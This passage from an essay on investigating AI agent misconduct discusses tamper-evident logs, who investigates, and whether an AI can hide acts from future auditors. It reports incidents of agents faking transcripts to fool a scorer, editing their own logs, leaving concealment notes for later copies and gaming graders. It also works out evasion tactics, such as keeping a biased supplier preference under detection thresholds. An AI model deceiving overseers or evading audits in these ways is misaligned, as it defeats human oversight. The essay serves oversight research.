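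An entry in which the agent incriminates itself is better evidence than its other entries, because the agent would have little reason to invent it. But the agent might have a reason to incriminate someone else.

It therefore matters who holds the records. The assistant OpenClaw can run commands on the machine that stores its transcript, whereas OpenAI's agents could not reach the system that held their earlier entries. Separate storage doesn't help if nobody collected the relevant entries, as Microsoft found when it tried to explain the theft of its signing key.

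An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes or remove the newest entries, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash. Digital signatures let a reader check which key signed an entry.

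None of these methods can prove that an entry was true when it was made. If the OpenAI agents' falsified tool calls had gone into a signed hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false versions. Having a separate program record each command on its way from the model to the tool, as Aegis does, helps because the agent then doesn't write its own record. Even then, the program could record a harmless-looking command and miss what a hidden background process did next.

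*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies an older principle of computer security, that a system that can't prevent every intrusion should at least record intrusions reliably. The proposed design creates a tamper-evident record of each decision about what an agent may do, including whose authority the agent was using. Tallam could reconstruct auditors' records in every trial of the core software, but has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

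### Privacy, storage and security

Complete records can expose confidential information, such as a customer's medical questions or a company's trade secrets. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but have not established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and letting investigators request fuller versions.

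As a partial compromise, a company could give an outside body a hash of each transcript while keeping the transcript private. The outside body could later check that a transcript was unchanged. But if the company deletes a transcript, it can't be recovered from its hash.

A large archive is also a target for thieves, since agents' logs often contain passwords and keys. Giving fewer people access lowers this risk, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice something wrong.

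Storing records can cost less than examining them. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine the 50 petabytes in its review, while keeping them would cost about $1 million a month at an assumed monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. A smaller company may still find storage too expensive, and Srikumar and Nguyen add that the records of one agent's work are often divided among organisations that don't share them. They propose a common format for agents' logs that includes rules on access and retention.

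Their advice to keep more detailed records of riskier work has a weakness, because someone has to judge the risk beforehand. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on web pages when it sent the false murder tip, and a company could easily have classed that work as low-risk.

### Who may investigate

The developer can usually start investigating soonest, because it has the records and knows its own systems. It also has the most to lose from the findings. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders usually don't check developers' internal analysis, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn.

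Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check its August risk report, gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and published its criticisms. According to The Next Web, one of the criticisms was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. But Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, and readers can't judge the redacted incident for themselves.

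After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to have access to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain models without certain data to test whether that data caused the misconduct. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower investigation. METR does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the access it describes could also help answer questions about motive that transcripts alone have left open.

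Outsiders whom a company invites depend on its permission, as the limits on the METR and Redwood investigators showed. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to make that level of detail public. Invited reviewers can still reach an unfavourable verdict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which used non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The larger weakness is that a company can decline to invite anyone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

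MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, describes a coalition's request for an independent government investigation, with help from outside auditors. Auditors would need the original transcripts to check a developer's account of an incident, because with only summaries they would have to trust the developer's choice of what to include. Governments can have powers that invited researchers lack, such as demanding records from several companies, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have the technical expertise to use them.

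Officials without such powers face the same obstacle as everyone else. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about its July search. They include which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, what the models' reasoning showed, and whether the three known break-ins were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

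## Whether an AI must plan for investigators it cannot know

An AI that wants to keep an act secret can't find out how long every log will last or who will eventually gain access to it. This uncertainty is the basis of an argument that fooling the people who are watching now is not enough:

1. An act stays hidden for good only if it survives every later investigation.
2. When the AI acts, it can't know what records, tools and allies later investigators will have.
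3. An AI that can predict its present observers therefore still can't be sure that the act will stay hidden for good.

The first premise is true by definition. The second held for the Olympic athletes, whom later chemistry exposed, and for the Golden State Killer, whom genealogy exposed. There is some evidence that it also holds for AI. *AuditBench* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. An AI auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, but in 8 of 16 when it also had a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Such tools didn't help with another behaviour, which the auditor found in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by making the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model hiding a behaviour would therefore have to guess which tool its auditors would use.

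Records can be just as unexpected. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) describe how the research organisation Transluce studied records from urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. Without needing the developer's transcripts, Transluce found that AI agents on ordinary data searches had tried to break into data providers' websites three times in May and June 2026. It also used the records to move the earliest known activity by such agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

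An AI that can't be sure of escaping detection may still escape it. Twenty independent investigations with a 10% chance each would catch the AI 88% of the time. But if investigations happen once a year, and the chance starts at 10% and halves each time because records disappear, the total chance of catching it never exceeds about 19%.

A model in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI that plans only for known checks can be caught by later ones. A company tests an AI coding assistant on 1,000 programs and, if it finds no deliberately insecure code, uses it for 10,000 more. The AI can't tell tests from real use and gains only from insecure programs that the company uses. Its best policy is to make about one program in 1,000 insecure, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If investigators later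 check another 2,000 programs equally well, its chance of escaping detection in both rounds falls to 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

Critics of the argument have four main replies. In each, they can accept that later investigators are unpredictable while questioning how much this would constrain an AI.

### Hidden only until the result is irreversible

An AI may need to stay unnoticed only until nobody can undo what it has done. Nobody can make a published secret private again, for example, though a bank can sometimes recover a payment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back an agent's work may be impossible if its actions were irreversible.

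If investigators find half of such acts within 12 months and continue at the same proportional rate, the share still hidden after t months is 0.5^(t/12). The last column of the table is based on a different assumption, explained below.

| Time since the act | Still hidden if all acts are eventually found | Still hidden if only a third are ever found |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 94% | 98% |
| Six months | 71% | 90% |
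| 12 months | 50% | 83% |
| Three years | About 12% | 71% |

Investigators who would find almost nine in ten acts within three years would therefore still be too late 94% of the time if the AI needed only a month. To find half of the acts in time, they would have to cut the median time to discovery from 12 months to one.

Published median times to discovery cover only discovered acts, so they make investigators look more effective than they are. The last column assumes that a third of acts are ever discovered, roughly the share that Dyck and colleagues estimated for company fraud, and that half of those are discovered within 12 months. Most acts are then still hidden after three years, although the published median would still be 12 months. The constant rate of discovery is also a simplification, because one disclosure can set off many searches at once and the chance of discovery can drop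 sharply when a log expires.

This reply works for fast acts with permanent results. It doesn't help an AI that wants to enrich a supplier over several years, because someone could stop the extra orders at any time. The AI also has to judge correctly which results are permanent. Athletes who won medals at the 2012 London Olympics probably thought the results were final, but officials later withdrew 31 of those medals.

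### Indifference to what happens later

Some AI systems might not care about anything after their current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one AI that wants only a high reward in the current training episode, and another that cares only about the reward that training credits to its current action. Neither would have a reason to hide from anyone except whoever or whatever sets the reward. A developer could make later checks matter to these AIs by withholding the reward until the checks were complete, but this would work only for checks that finish during training.

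There is evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in beliefs had little effect on the honesty of a version from early in training but a large effect on that of a late version.

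The experiment didn't test whether the models would consider an investigator who arrived months later. If they ignored that possibility, it wouldn't restrain them, but they would also have no reason to remove traces that the grader couldn't see, so their acts should be comparatively easy to reconstruct.

### Conduct that would look innocent to anyone

An AI could avoid having to predict investigators by doing only what an honest system might have done. Kovařík and colleagues include this option, which they call "pretend", in another version of their model. The AI advances its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. By assumption, it gains less from this than from open misbehaviour but more than from honest work, so an AI with bad aims never chooses honest work.

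In the model, though, the AI has to fool only one evaluator with known abilities. It is harder to behave in a way that would look innocent to any investigator. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a monitoring method that compares the behaviour of different groups of agents and shows people whatever is unusually common in one group. The method needs no list of misconduct, so a habit that breaks no known rule can attract attention because other agents don't share it.

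This caution would sharply limit the agent that secretly prefers supplier A. If it gives A 52% of the orders, the bias is almost undetectable in a single day of fifty orders. To be equally hard to detect over a million orders, the agent could give A only about 140 extra orders in total, compared with 20,000 at the 52% rate. The number of extra orders it can safely give A grows only with the square root of the number of orders that someone might combine. The agent would have to choose its rate in advance, without knowing whether anyone would ever combine them.

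Guarding against unknown investigators can require almost nothing of an AI when it makes a single ordinary-looking decision, such as awarding one contract, so the argument from unknown investigators has little force in such cases unless another record, such as the AI's reasoning, reveals why it made the choice.

### Misjudging the risk

An AI may also act because it underestimates the chance of discovery. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits. After a long enough run without audits, the firm expects few in future, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible. An AI could draw a similar conclusion from years in which developers rarely searched their stored transcripts.

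The argument is therefore about what an AI would have to do to stay hidden, and is not a basis for predicting that an AI will hold back. A badly informed AI is more likely to be found out, but possibly only after it has done the damage.

### The reader that the Hugging Face agents imagined

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged who would read their transcripts. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any of their tasks, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check whether each agent had obtained its flag through the intended weakness.

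The agents tried hard to mislead this scorer. Those that had already seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because the evidence was in their transcripts. Over 15% of the assignments that one coordinating agent gave out were for manipulating transcripts. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had successfully tampered with tool calls, and others had crashed or disabled their own runs trying.

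Yet the models showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, even though it contained their plans for the deception and a scorer with the full transcript would have read it. They also rarely reasoned about hiding from people, who eventually examined the transcripts.

This is good evidence that an AI can be skilled at altering records and still have a poor idea of who will read them. The agents based their beliefs on a sensible source, but it described a check that OpenAI wasn't using. Even if the scorer had existed, the agents overlooked some of what it would have had access to.

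The case is weak evidence about more capable systems. The agents were trying to get a passing score, so they had little reason to plan for investigators who would arrive weeks later, and we can't tell how well they would have done if they had tried. A more capable model might realise that its reasoning was being recorded. Later models can also learn from the published accounts of how investigators traced the agents' messages.

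Lemieux and Abouzeid describe another case from 2026, in which an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It was hiding from someone who was already suspicious, which requires much less foresight than planning for an unknown investigator.

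During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model left written instructions for their later selves to conceal mistakes. A monitor that read 20% of the training samples caught this six weeks later. The copies had created a new record of the concealment by planning it in writing.

### Deterrence by certainty and by speed

The prospect of later discovery might still make an actor behave better. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, people break a rule if they expect to gain more than they would lose, on average, from punishment. This average loss is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. In the simplest version, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, because the average loss is 1 in both cases.

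Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One study in Florida found almost no drop in offending when young people turned 18 and faced much harsher courts. Another study found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people pay overdue fines.

Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, and finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. If AI agents responded as people do, live monitoring would restrain them more than the chance of someone reading the transcript later.

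The effect of delay is less clear. A review from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood and ahead of its severity. Nagin notes that researchers have paid less attention to speed, partly because it is hard to measure, and that even the theory is ambiguous. A person is always better off paying a fine later, but someone facing prison may prefer to get it over with. For a person who discounts future costs by 10% a year, a 20% chance of a fine of 100 counts as 20 if the fine is immediate, but only about 7.7 if it comes ten years later.

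Some of these findings depend on features of human life. Nagin suggests that certainty matters partly because an arrest alone can bring disapproval from family and friends, whatever the sentence. He also notes that people commit fewer crimes as they age, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. A model's working life may be only a year or two, so a discovery after its retirement might not affect it. But if it had aims that later models could still advance, even a late discovery could matter to it.

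Becker's basic comparison applies to any system that expects to lose something it values if discovered and acts on that expectation, even if the system has no fear or lifespan. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, argue that penalties can deter an advanced AI because it "internalises criminal sanctions as costs". *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* accepts that punishing AI might deter, but concludes that the costs and radical legal changes would not be justified.

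Lemieux and Abouzeid, by contrast, find no sign in the incidents of 2026 that agents anticipated a sanction, and point out that developers, their partners and victims bore the consequences. Both views could be right, since Nerantzi and Sartor are writing about an AI that weighs the consequences it would face, and the agents in those incidents may not have considered sanctions. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes deterring people instead, by persuading outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI inside an organisation would fail and become known.

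Frequent checks can also work better than severe ones in training, where the effect doesn't depend on fear. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a flawed automatic grader and audited some of its answers at random. A better grader rescored each audited answer, and the researchers subtracted a fine if the flawed grader had overrated it by too much. They varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product at 1.

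AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with heavy fines on 2% of answers, and 71.4% with light fines on 20%. The simple version of Becker's theory predicts no difference between the two kinds of audit. The difference is partly technical, because rare, huge fines let a few answers dominate the training. Every audit took effect immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to the prospect of discovery months later.

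When a fixed rule chose which answers to audit, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. This may mean that the model was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits could be due to chance. If the effect is real, checks have an advantage when an AI can't predict them.

### What late discovery is good for

Discovering that an agent exploited a weakness can be useful even if it deters nothing, because the system's owner can repair the weakness before someone else finds it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its Medicare statistics portal within days of OpenAI's warning, although the agent had used it twelve weeks earlier.

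Developers can also correct the training that led to the behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic restarted one model's training after mistakenly training an early version on misbehaviour. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely, which gives them an alternative to cheating when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

One discovery can expose the same flaw in many copies of a model. If 1,000 copies each act on a flaw once, and each act has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the chances are independent. Under that assumption, an AI that wanted to protect every copy would need each one to be far more careful than a single actor would need to be.

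A discovered act can also become a test for later models. When Anthropic recreated the situations behind the break-ins, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Retraining a model on such discoveries is risky, because a model penalised for visible misconduct may learn to hide it. Criminologists call the human equivalent restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change how they offend instead of stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that training penalties may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. For example, a developer could keep some discovered incidents out of training and use them only to test whether the misconduct has stopped.
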